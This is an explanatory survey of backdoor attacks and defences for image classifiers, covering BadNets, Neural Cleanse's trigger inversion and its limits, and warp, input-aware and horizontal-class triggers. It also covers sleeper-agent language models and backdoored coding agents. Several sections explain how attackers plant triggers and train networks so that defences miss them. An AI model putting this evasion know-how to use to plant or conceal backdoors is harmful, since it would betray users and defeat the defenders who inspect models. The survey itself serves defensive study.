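# Backdoor defences for image and text classifiers, and why their assumptions do not carry over to language models

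## What a backdoor is and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern, a string of text or some other condition the attacker has chosen. Without it, the model works as its users expect. The earliest demonstrations on neural networks date from 2017. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, and researchers built the first defences for these classifiers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can also have backdoors. A language model is called a sleeper agent if it normally follows one policy but switches to another, usually harmful, policy when a trigger is present.

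### A digit classifier and a white square

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It uses MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that labels each image 0 to 9 with 99.5% accuracy. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels. They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), an early defence, illustrates the attack with a white square as the mark and "4" as the false label. The network learns to read digits as usual, and also learns to label any digit with a white square in the corner as 4.

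The white square is the trigger, and the label 4 is the target, which is the output the attacker wants from the model when the trigger is present. The target is a class label in a classifier, but in a model that generates text it is a particular text or a kind of behaviour.

Three quantities describe such an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or planted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target. Write f for the model, x for a test image with true label y, T(x) for the same image with the trigger stamped on it, and t for the target. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, then define the last two quantities as probabilities over the test images:

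- clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]
- attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

Authors calculate these measures slightly differently. A network without a backdoor would score roughly 10% on the second formula, because about a tenth of all digits are 4s. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) avoids this by leaving images of the target class out of the test. Poisoning rates also depend on the denominator. If an attacker adds 6,000 stamped copies to MNIST's 60,000 training images, the poisoning rate is 10% relative to the original set and 9.1% relative to the enlarged one.

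Gu and colleagues tried the attack on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. On stamped images the network missed the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time, and on clean images its error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. Poisoned images making up 10% of the training set were enough. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with a white 4×4-pixel square, it succeeded 99.90% of the time, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for the same network trained on clean data. A buyer who tests this model on held-out digits will find nothing wrong, because none of those digits has a square in the corner.

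Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on a real stop sign. They trained a traffic-sign detector to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it bore a small sticker, and it did so for more than 90% of the marked stop signs in their test images. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

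### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example also makes a model err through a small change to the input, but the attacker does not alter the model. The attacker computes a change that pushes one particular image over a decision boundary of a normally trained network, and the same change will usually fail on another image. With a backdoor, the attacker has altered the model beforehand, so they can choose almost any trigger and use it repeatedly.

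A universal adversarial patch is a pattern, computed from an untampered model, that makes the model misclassify many different images. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a kind of "ghost" backdoor, since it exists without anyone planting it. The paper notes that the patch's appearance depends on the model, whereas an attacker chooses a trigger freely, and that a planted trigger usually succeeds far more often. When a defender searches a model for triggers, finding a pattern that flips many images to one label therefore does not by itself prove that somebody planted it.

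Ordinary data poisoning has a different purpose from a backdoor attack. The conventional poisoner wants the model to perform worse overall, so the damage shows up in any routine accuracy test. Teaching a face recogniser to label photographs of Barack Obama as Bill Gates also counts as ordinary poisoning for Wang and colleagues, because the mistake needs no trigger. The term is confusing because poisoning the training data is also the most common way to plant a backdoor. In that sense, "poisoning" refers to the method used to create the hidden behaviour.

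### Two routes in, and what each leaves the defender

Gao and colleagues list six points at which a backdoor can enter, including the software libraries developers use for training. Two routes account for most cases.

On the first, the attacker plants examples in data that an honest developer will later collect, and needs no access to the developer's computers. Guo and colleagues describe poisoned samples left on the internet as bait, and Gao and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model for which OpenAI gathered text from web pages that Reddit users had interacted with. Sometimes the attacker can also set the labels of the planted examples. If the developer does the labelling, the attacker has to find poisoned images that look right under their correct labels. In both cases the attacker has reason to plant few examples, because the developer may inspect the data, and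 a few can be enough. Guo and colleagues cite an attack on a face recogniser, triggered by black-framed glasses, that succeeded more than 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of about 0.01%.

The second route is to tamper with a model and pass it on. The victim may have paid an outside firm to train the model or downloaded it from a public repository. The attacker then controls the data, the poisoning rate, the training procedure and the weights, which are the stored numbers that determine what the network computes. Further training by the victim does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model retrained in the same way from an original without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

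A defender's options depend on which of these things happened and on what the defender has in hand.

| The defender's position | What the defender holds | What the defender can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on collected data | Training data, control of the training, weights | Training examples, the finished model, inputs during use |
| Receives a finished model | Weights and, usually, a few clean samples | The model, inputs during use |
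| Uses a model through someone else's service | Query access only | Inputs and the model's outputs |

The middle row is the setting Wang and colleagues assume, in which the defender has a trained network, a set of correctly labelled samples, and enough computing power to run and modify the network. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if it needs to see the weights and the activity of individual neurons, and black-box if it needs only inputs and outputs. They also require a detector to catch triggered inputs or backdoored models without raising many false alarms on clean ones, and a removal method to bring the attack success rate close to zero while leaving clean accuracy about where it was. The accuracy requirement matters because a method could otherwise remove the backdoor by ruining the model.

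Both routes matter for the language models that companies now deploy as agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft account, discusses attacks on the supply chain of post-training, the further training that turns a general language model into a product such as a coding agent. It names the same two routes, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), and lists remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on somebody else's machine, among the consequences. A backdoor can do more harm in a coding agent than in a digit classifier, where it causes a misread digit, because the agent can act on the computer it runs on.

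Other Microsoft researchers showed in the same month that an attacker can implant a backdoor in an agent by editing its weights directly, without retraining. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the company has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Even models that an organisation has built itself are exposed, because an intruder who gains access to the stored weights can edit them. Inspecting the training data would not reveal such a backdoor. The researchers found that AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with a trusted copy from before the tampering. A defender may not have such a copy, and none exists if the attacker trained the model from the start.

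### One label, or one token after another

An image classifier gives its whole answer in one step. The digit network computes ten probabilities, one per label, and reports the label with the highest. A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and its vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can read and write. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one step resembles the output of a classifier with 50,257 labels. But an answer takes many steps, and there are about 10^94 possible sequences of only twenty tokens, many of which differ in wording and mean the same thing. The selection also usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different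 answers. A backdoor in such a model need not be tied to any particular sequence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a learned conditional instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen activity when the trigger phrase appears.

### Five assumptions

The white square is an easy trigger to defend against, but the definition of a backdoor allows harder ones. Gu and colleagues define a trigger as any property of the input that the attacker chooses. Formally, it is a function that returns 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for the rest, and it can depend on anything in the input. They also let the attacker's chosen label vary with the input. In one of their experiments, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, so a stamped 3 was read as a 4 and a stamped 4 as a 5.

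Defences built for classifiers rely on features of the standard example. Wang and colleagues are explicit about several of these. They expect the trigger to be small, because a large one would risk discovery, and to work on arbitrary inputs. They also examine the model's output labels one at a time. Five assumptions recur across the early defences, though few methods need all of them.

1. The trigger is small. It changes only a little of the input, so a defender can look for unusually small changes that have a large effect.
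2. The trigger sits in one place. A defender who has located it on one image knows where to look on the next.
3. The trigger is a fixed pattern. The same pixels or the same words appear every time, and a single reconstruction describes them all.
4. The trigger works on any input. A defender can then test a candidate on whatever clean samples are to hand, without knowing which inputs the attacker had in mind. The usual name for such a trigger is a universal trigger.
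5. The target is one of a short list of labels. A defender who does not know the target can try every label in turn, which for the digit classifier means ten searches.

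## Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier: Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse to inspect a trained network and find out whether it has a backdoor, which label the backdoor targets, and what the trigger looks like. The method is a form of trigger inversion, which means searching a model for an input change that acts as a trigger. The defender does this without seeing any poisoned images.

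Wang and colleagues tried the easier method of checking whether the network's ordinary mistakes leaned towards the target label. This consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic-sign classifier, so they looked instead for a trace that any working trigger must leave in the network.

### A shortcut into the target class

In the backdoored digit network, adding a white square of sixteen pixels to the corner of a picture of any other digit is enough to make the network label it a 4. A clean network would require a much larger change, because the same alteration would have to hide the strokes of every other digit and add enough of a 4 to replace them.

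A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and an image changes its label when it crosses a boundary. Training on stamped images creates new pieces of the target's region close to all the other regions. Wang and colleagues call these pieces shortcuts. Write δ(t) for the smallest change that sends every input to the target t, δ(i) for the smallest change that sends every input to some other label i, and |T| for the size of the trigger. Their central claim is then:

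δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

The left half follows almost directly from the definition of a backdoor. The trigger is itself a change that sends every input to t, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. Real triggers fail on a few images in a hundred, so this bound is approximate. It also requires a universal trigger, which is the fourth of the five assumptions. The right half is not guaranteed. It holds if the attacker has kept the trigger small, which is the first assumption, and if no equally small change sends every input to a label that nobody attacked.

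### The search for one label

The defender picks a label t and supposes that it is the target. The next step is to write down what it means to stamp a trigger on an image:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is a clean image and x' is the same image with the trigger on it. Δ is the pattern, an image the same size as x. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern overwrites the image there. A value of 0 leaves the original pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and 0.5 blends the two equally. In a colour image, the same mask value applies to a pixel's red, green and blue values.

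For the white square in the digit images, the mask is 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied needed only these two values. Neural Cleanse also allows values in between because its search changes the mask in small steps, which would be impossible if every value had to be 0 or 1.

The formula uses the same m and Δ for every image, so it relies on the second and third assumptions, that the trigger always appears in the same place and always looks the same.

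The defender then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x')) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. The network's output f(x') is the set of probabilities it gives to the labels for the stamped image. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to t. It is near zero when the network is almost certain of t and grows as that probability falls. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, or simply the sum of all its values. For a 4×4 square it is 16. The number λ sets how much the search penalises a large mask. The network's weights do not change at any point, only m and Δ do.

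If λ were zero, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of a 4. If λ were very large, the mask would be almost empty and the images would keep their labels. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the change small while still giving more than 99% of the clean images label t. They report that detection does not depend much on that threshold.

With λ set this way, the search goes on until almost every image has changed its label, so it finds something that works like a trigger for clean labels too. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the reconstructed triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time in both backdoored models and a clean one. A high success rate is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, and Neural Cleanse can detect one only by the size of the mask.

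### Comparing the labels

The defender repeats the search for every label, which gives one mask norm per label, and then has to decide whether the smallest norm is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To compute it, one takes the median of all the norms, measures how far each norm lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is

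| norm of the label − median | / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 rescales the MAD to equal the standard deviation when the numbers follow a normal distribution. A label with an index above 2 is an outlier. Only outliers on the small side matter, because a label that is unusually hard to reach does not suggest a backdoor.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier has ten labels and the searches return masks with norms 12, 58, 61, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 79 and 83.

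- The median is 68, halfway between 66 and 70.
- The distances from it are 56, 10, 7, 4, 2, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 15, and their median is 7.
- The label with norm 12 has an index of 56 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 5.4.
- The next smallest norm, 58, has an index of just under 1.

The defender would conclude that the model has a backdoor and that the label with norm 12 is its target. Medians are useful here because the outlier barely affects them. The standard deviation of the same ten numbers is about 19, mostly because of the 12 itself, so the 12 lies only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

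Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that Neural Cleanse's outlier test cannot work on a classifier with two labels. With only two norms, the median lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is that same distance. The anomaly index is then 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the norms are. A spam filter or a test for one disease would therefore always pass, even with a backdoor.

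### Six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks. They made four by poisoning the training data, as in BadNets, adding a white square to the bottom right corner of 10% to 20% of the training images. The square covered roughly 1% of each image. The other two networks came from earlier work on an attack called Trojan Attack, which starts from a trained network and does not need the original training data. It picks certain internal neurons, designs a trigger that activates them as strongly as possible, and retrains the network to connect those neurons with the target. Its two triggers, a square and a watermark made of text and a symbol, each covered 7% of the image.

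| Model | Task | Labels | Norm of the attacker's trigger | Norm of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 10 | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | Faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig | Faces | 65 | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Square | Faces | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Watermark | Faces | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean version of each had one below 2. The result was the same when the defender searched with only half of the test images instead of the training set. In each case, the trigger reconstructed for the target label had a smaller norm than the trigger for any label the attacker had not targeted.

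The method also wrongly flagged some labels besides the real target, 23 in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem. They argue that the flagged labels really are easier to reach than the rest, which a user would want to know, and that patching them as well lowers accuracy by less than 1%. This is a fair answer for a defender who wants to repair the model, but it helps less in deciding whether somebody tampered with it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" backdoors that models acquire from accidental patterns in their training data, such as cows that always stand on grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these just like planted ones.

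The threshold of 2 is also inexact. Wang and colleagues say that an index above 2 means a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier. This assumes that the norms follow a normal distribution, but they acknowledge that norms are never negative and that their distribution is skewed. If the norms were normally distributed, the test would flag about 2.3% of labels by chance. That would be about 29 false alarms in the clean YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels, but the test produced none. The threshold is best treated as an empirical rule that correctly classified twelve models as clean or backdoored.

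The running time grows with the number of labels. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, each label of YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds on average, and all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. For the larger Trojan models, a full search could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore added a faster version. The search finds a rough answer early and spends most of its time refining it, so the ranking of the labels by norm has mostly settled after about ten steps. The defender can stop there and finish the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest norms, plus another 100 random labels to estimate the normal spread. On YouTube Face, this took 1.3 hours. It found the target with an index of 3.92, against 3.91 for the full search, and raised 9 false alarms instead of 23. The defender must still run the early steps for every label, which becomes a problem for models whose outputs do not come from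 a short list.

### How close the recovered trigger comes to the real one

In the four models with poisoned training data, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the attacker's and looked roughly like it. It was always a little smaller, and in PubFig much smaller, with some pixels missing. In the colour models, many of its pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. First, a network does not learn the exact shape and colour of the square it was trained on, so a slightly different pattern may work better. Second, the penalty on the mask removes any pixel that is not needed to activate the backdoor.

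In the two Trojan models, by contrast, the recovered triggers were in other parts of the image, did not resemble the originals, and had norms about six and eleven times smaller, but they still activated the backdoor. Retraining chosen neurons had also affected other neurons, so many patterns could activate the backdoor, and the search returned the smallest of them.

Appearance is therefore a poor measure of whether the search has found the same backdoor. Wang and colleagues instead examined the activations of neurons in the second-to-last layer, meaning how strongly each neuron responds to an input. They ranked the neurons by how much more strongly they responded to triggered images than to clean ones. The top 1% were enough to make the backdoor work with all the other neurons in that layer set to zero. In the digit network, the average activation of these top neurons was 1.19 on clean images,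 4.20 with the recovered trigger and 4.74 with the original. The match was looser in Trojan Square, where the corresponding averages were 2.14, 8.10 and 17.11.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the neurons separately for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The match was again looser for the Trojan models, with ratios of 0.10 and 0.12, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 for the models with poisoned data. The recovered trigger activates the backdoor in all six models, but in the two Trojan models it does so largely through different neurons from the attacker's trigger. This matters for the repairs, which all start from the recovered trigger.

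### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

The quickest way to use the recovered trigger is to filter incoming images. The defender records which neurons the trigger activates and rejects any input that activates them above a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean images and images with the attacker's original trigger. When the threshold was set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in the four models trained on poisoned data, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

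A filter leaves the backdoor in place. To remove it, the defender can prune the network by setting neurons' outputs to zero, starting with the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. Fine-Pruning, an earlier method, prunes without knowing the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. Pruning only the top 1% did not stop the attack, even though those neurons were sufficient to activate the backdoor, because lower-ranked neurons could also activate it.

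The effect of pruning also depends on the layer. YouTube Face has only 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer, and many of them serve both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Removing the backdoor there cut clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer, which is earlier in the network, brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four models trained on poisoned data and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8%. In the Trojan Square model, pruning 30% of the neurons stopped the recovered trigger about nine times in ten, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender would have only the recovered trigger to test with, and so would have wrongly concluded that the repair had succeeded.

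The third use is unlearning, which means training the network to give the right answer despite the trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data (all of it for PubFig, which has few images), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network for one pass on the result. The last column of the table shows the results of the same retraining on clean images alone. All attack success rates are for the attacker's original trigger.

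| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after unlearning | Attack success rate before | After unlearning | After retraining on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54% → 97.69% | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 96.51% → 92.91% | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.50% → 97.90% | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 95.69% → 97.38% | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 70.80% → 79.20% | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
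| Trojan Watermark | 71.40% → 78.80% | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the first four rows, ordinary retraining on clean images barely weakens the backdoors, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the recovered trigger. The Trojan backdoors depend on a few heavily adjusted neurons, which almost any further training disrupts, so it matters little that the recovered trigger is a poor match for the attacker's. In most of the models, unlearning with the attacker's actual trigger worked slightly better than unlearning with the recovered one.

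These figures measure only one trigger per model, the one the attacker planted. Later work on other models suggests that this test is too narrow. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored networks on correctly labelled images that carried the original trigger. This brought that trigger's success rate close to chance in most cases, but other patterns often still made the network predict the attacker's target class. They computed a separate pattern for each image, so an attacker could not reuse one as a sticker. Even so, a low attack success rate after unlearning shows only that the known trigger rarely works, and other patterns may still produce the same target class.

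### The authors' own tests of its limits

Having built the method on a small white square, Wang and colleagues went on to attack it with triggers that fit it less well.

They first varied the trigger's appearance, replacing the white square with one whose pixels had random colours, in case an irregular pattern was harder for the search to reconstruct. Neural Cleanse detected it in all four models they tried, and unlearning brought the attack success rate below 4.2%. The defence also worked on triangles and checkerboards in the traffic-sign model. These results only weakly test the third assumption, that the trigger is a fixed pattern. The noisy square looks complicated, but it is the same on every image, so one Δ can still describe it.

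Large triggers were a more serious test, because they directly contradict the first assumption. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on the 32×32 traffic-sign images from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, and the recovered mask grew with it. Once the square was larger than 14×14, about 19% of the image, the mask's norm was no longer distinguishable from those of the other labels and the anomaly index dropped below 2. In the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the method could still detect a trigger covering 39% of the image, but on MNIST the limit was 18%. The limit depends on how large a change the other labels require, which Wang and colleagues expect to increase with the number of labels. A white square that large would be easy to notice, but they concede that an attacker may find ways to make a large trigger less obvious, and later inversion methods had to deal with such triggers.

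In the next experiment, several labels each had their own trigger. The fifth assumption, that the target is one of a short list, still holds here, and the search can try each label as before. However, the outlier test also requires most labels to be clean, and this condition fails. Suppose five labels in the ten-label illustration have triggers with norms 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, while the other five have norms 70, 72, 75, 79 and 83. The median falls to 43, between the two groups and far from every label's norm. The MAD therefore rises to 29.5, and the smallest norm gets an index of only 0.7.

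In practice, detection became very difficult sooner than that, once more than 8 of the 43 labels in the traffic-sign model were targets. The method could handle up to 3 target labels out of 10 on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. Reconstruction still returned the correct trigger for every target, so a suspicious defender could inspect the patterns by eye. The defender could also skip detection and patch every label. When all 43 traffic-sign labels were targets, unlearning the recovered trigger for each reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

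The opposite arrangement has one target and many triggers. Wang and colleagues trained the traffic-sign model to respond to a white 4×4 square in any of nine positions: the corners, the middles of the edges, and the centre. Each worked more than 90% of the time. This mildly violates the second assumption, that the trigger sits in one place, and part of the third, that a single reconstruction can describe it. One run of the method found and patched only one of the nine squares. After three rounds of detection and patching, each of the nine succeeded less than 5% of the time. However, nine positions are still few, and each square alone is a small, fixed trigger that the formula can describe.

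The last test concerned triggers that work only on some classes, such as one that turns a 7 into a 4 but leaves every other digit alone. These triggers violate the fourth assumption, so the bound on which the method rests no longer holds. A shortcut that works only on 7s does not help a search for one change that turns every digit into a 4. Wang and colleagues therefore searched separately for each pair of a true class and a target, using only images of the true class, and then looked for outliers among the pairs. They tested this on MNIST with a backdoor for one pair, and detection and removal both succeeded.

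This multiplies the computation time by the number of labels. The increase is manageable for ten digits, but for the face recogniser, 5.2 hours would become about 278 days. Neural Cleanse suggests that a divide-and-conquer search over groups of classes could reduce the extra factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but leaves the detailed evaluation to later work.

None of the five tests removes the list of labels. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Regula Sub-rosa* that Neural Cleanse cannot check a general-purpose model for a backdoor whose target label a customer will add only later, because the search needs that label.

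### Small fixed triggers in deeper networks

All of these tests changed the attack, whereas Qiu and colleagues changed the network. They kept the attack easy by meeting all five assumptions, using a small fixed patch that covered 3.5% of the image, with one target and no restriction on the input. They trained clean and backdoored versions of four larger networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The patch worked more than 99% of the time in every backdoored model.

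Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean version from the backdoored one in one of the eight cases, the shallowest network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two cases and neither in the other five. As the networks got deeper, the recovered triggers tended to look less like the patch and more like objects of the target class. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the more abstract features of a deep network make the reconstruction harder. A small trigger did not produce an unusually small recovered mask, so the right half of the inequality did not hold, even though the attacker had done nothing to evade detection. Qiu and colleagues still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

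Other re-tests have had better results, at least for simple triggers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on poisoned models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks across different networks but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a method that leaves the poisoned images with their correct labels. Results varied with the network and the dataset, so the six out of six that Wang and colleagues reported is not a general detection rate.

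Reconstructing triggers has lasted better as an approach than Neural Cleanse itself. Reese and colleagues call it trigger inversion, and describe it as arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, which ran from 2020 and covered both language models and image classifiers. It required a lot of computation. They also found that a technique built for one kind of model often fails on another, and that teams had to do substantial work to move between them.

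## Image triggers with no fixed size or place

Unlike the white square in BadNets, some image triggers cover the whole picture, move pixels instead of painting over them, or look different in every picture. These all work on ordinary classifiers with a short list of labels, so the assumptions about size and place had failed in computer vision before language models gave a new reason to doubt them.

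### Blends, filters and warps

Blend, the simplest of these triggers, dates from 2017, before Neural Cleanse. The attacker lays a faint picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, over the whole image. The Neural Cleanse formula can describe this because a blend is a fixed pattern with the same low mask value at every pixel. The difficulty is that the mask is large. At 10% opacity on a 32×32 image, its values add up to about 102, compared with 16 for the 4×4 square.

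Sources disagree about whether Neural Cleanse still finds such a trigger. Qiu and colleagues write that a transparent overlay on the whole image easily defeats it, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) lists blends among the triggers Neural Cleanse can miss. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who compare 12 attacks and 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, group Blend with BadNets as fixed patterns that methods like Neural Cleanse handle well. Opacity may explain part of the disagreement. In the traffic-sign experiment described earlier, Neural Cleanse failed to find the trigger once the opaque square had more than 196 pixels. Measured as an equivalent number of opaque pixels, a 10% blend of the whole image is well below that limit and a 20% blend is slightly above it.

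*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports the highest anomaly index that Neural Cleanse found for any label in each model. Two backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 0.81 and 1.65, and a clean one scored 1.32. All three scores are below the threshold of 2, and the clean model looks more suspicious than one of the backdoored ones.

A style change alters nearly every pixel but preserves the picture's content. The attacker may apply an Instagram filter such as Kelvin or Moon, or use a generative network to redraw the picture in another style. The change to each pixel depends on its original colour. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) trained 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a filter as the trigger. K-arm, a faster method related to Neural Cleanse that concentrates on the most promising labels,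 classified all 20 as clean.

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, added nothing to the image at all. Their trigger is a slight warp, which they make as follows:

1. They lay a 4×4 grid of control points over the image, give each point a random shift, and scale the shifts to a chosen strength.
2. They interpolate smoothly between the points, so that every pixel has a shift of its own, and clip any shift that would reach outside the image.
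3. They redraw the image, taking the colour of each pixel from the shifted position.

The attacker uses the same set of shifts on every image, but their effect depends on the picture. A patch of plain sky hardly changes, while the edge of a traffic sign moves a little. No single mask and pattern can reproduce this. The attack succeeded 98.8% to 99.9% of the time on four datasets. When 40 people tried to pick out altered traffic signs, they took 38.6% of the warped ones for genuine, compared with at most 8.7% for each of four older kinds of trigger.

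Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor when networks were trained only on clean and warped images. These networks had learned small pixel-level traces that the warping leaves, so the search found a suspiciously small mask of scattered points. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a third kind of training example, which they call noise mode. They warped some images with randomly disturbed versions of the shifts and kept the correct labels, so the network had to learn the exact warp. Neural Cleanse then flagged none of the backdoored models on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it gave them lower scores than clean models.

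### Triggers that depend on the rest of the picture

A warping attack applies the same warp to every image, but an earlier attack, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), gives each image its own trigger. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, alongside the classifier to produce a pattern for each image. One term in the training loss penalises the generator when two different images get similar patterns. The classifier also trains on images that carry a pattern made for another image, and these keep their correct labels.

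On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the classifier gave the target label to more than 99% of images that carried the pattern made for them. When images carried a pattern made for another image, it still classified 88% to 97% of them correctly. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor, because no single small pattern triggers it on every image. An attacker can still trigger the backdoor on any input, but only by running the generator to make a pattern for that input.

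The horizontal class backdoor defeats the search even though its trigger is a small white square in a fixed place. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made the square work only on images that also have some harmless feature, such as rain in pictures of traffic signs or a smile in pictures of faces. The feature is unrelated to the classifier's task and appears in many classes. The classifier gives a rainy stop sign with the square the target label, but it still labels a dry stop sign with the same square correctly.

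To plant the backdoor, the attacker stamps the square on some rainy images and gives them the target label, then stamps it on an equal number of dry images and leaves their labels correct. With 12% of the traffic-sign data poisoned this way, the classifier assigned the target label to 98.9% of rainy images with the square, but to only 1.1% of dry images with it.

Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse 20 times on each of 20 such models, half of them for traffic signs and half for faces. It missed the backdoor every time, with average anomaly indices from 1.55 to 1.72. The trigger satisfies the assumptions about size, place and fixed pattern, and violates only the assumption that it works on any input. The remedy from the Neural Cleanse paper, a separate search for each pair of classes, does not help because every class contains dry pictures on which the square does nothing. A defender would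 have to guess the feature and collect clean images that have it.

In all three attacks, the attacker also trains the network on correctly labelled near misses of the trigger: a slightly wrong warp, a pattern meant for another image, or the square without the rain. Without these examples, a network may learn a simpler cue that a defender can find, as the first WaNet models did. Adding them is easiest for an attacker who controls the training, although Ma and colleagues did it by poisoning data alone.

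### FeatureRE: searching the internal features

By 2022 it was clear that searching over pixels would miss many triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues developed FeatureRE, which searches inside the network instead. They reasoned that any trigger that works on every image must produce some internal signal that determines the label regardless of what else is in the image.

Wang, Mei and colleagues cut the network in two at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image x into a list of internal features a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns those features into label probabilities. Suppose the layer has 100 features and the backdoor depends on five of them. When those five take certain values, B outputs the target label, whatever the other 95 are. The points with those five values fixed form a flat slice of the 100-dimensional feature space, and the paper calls this slice a hyperplane.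 The researchers plotted the features of CIFAR-10 models backdoored with six different attacks, including warps, filters and input-specific patterns. Most of the triggered images lay close to such a hyperplane, and the clean images did not.

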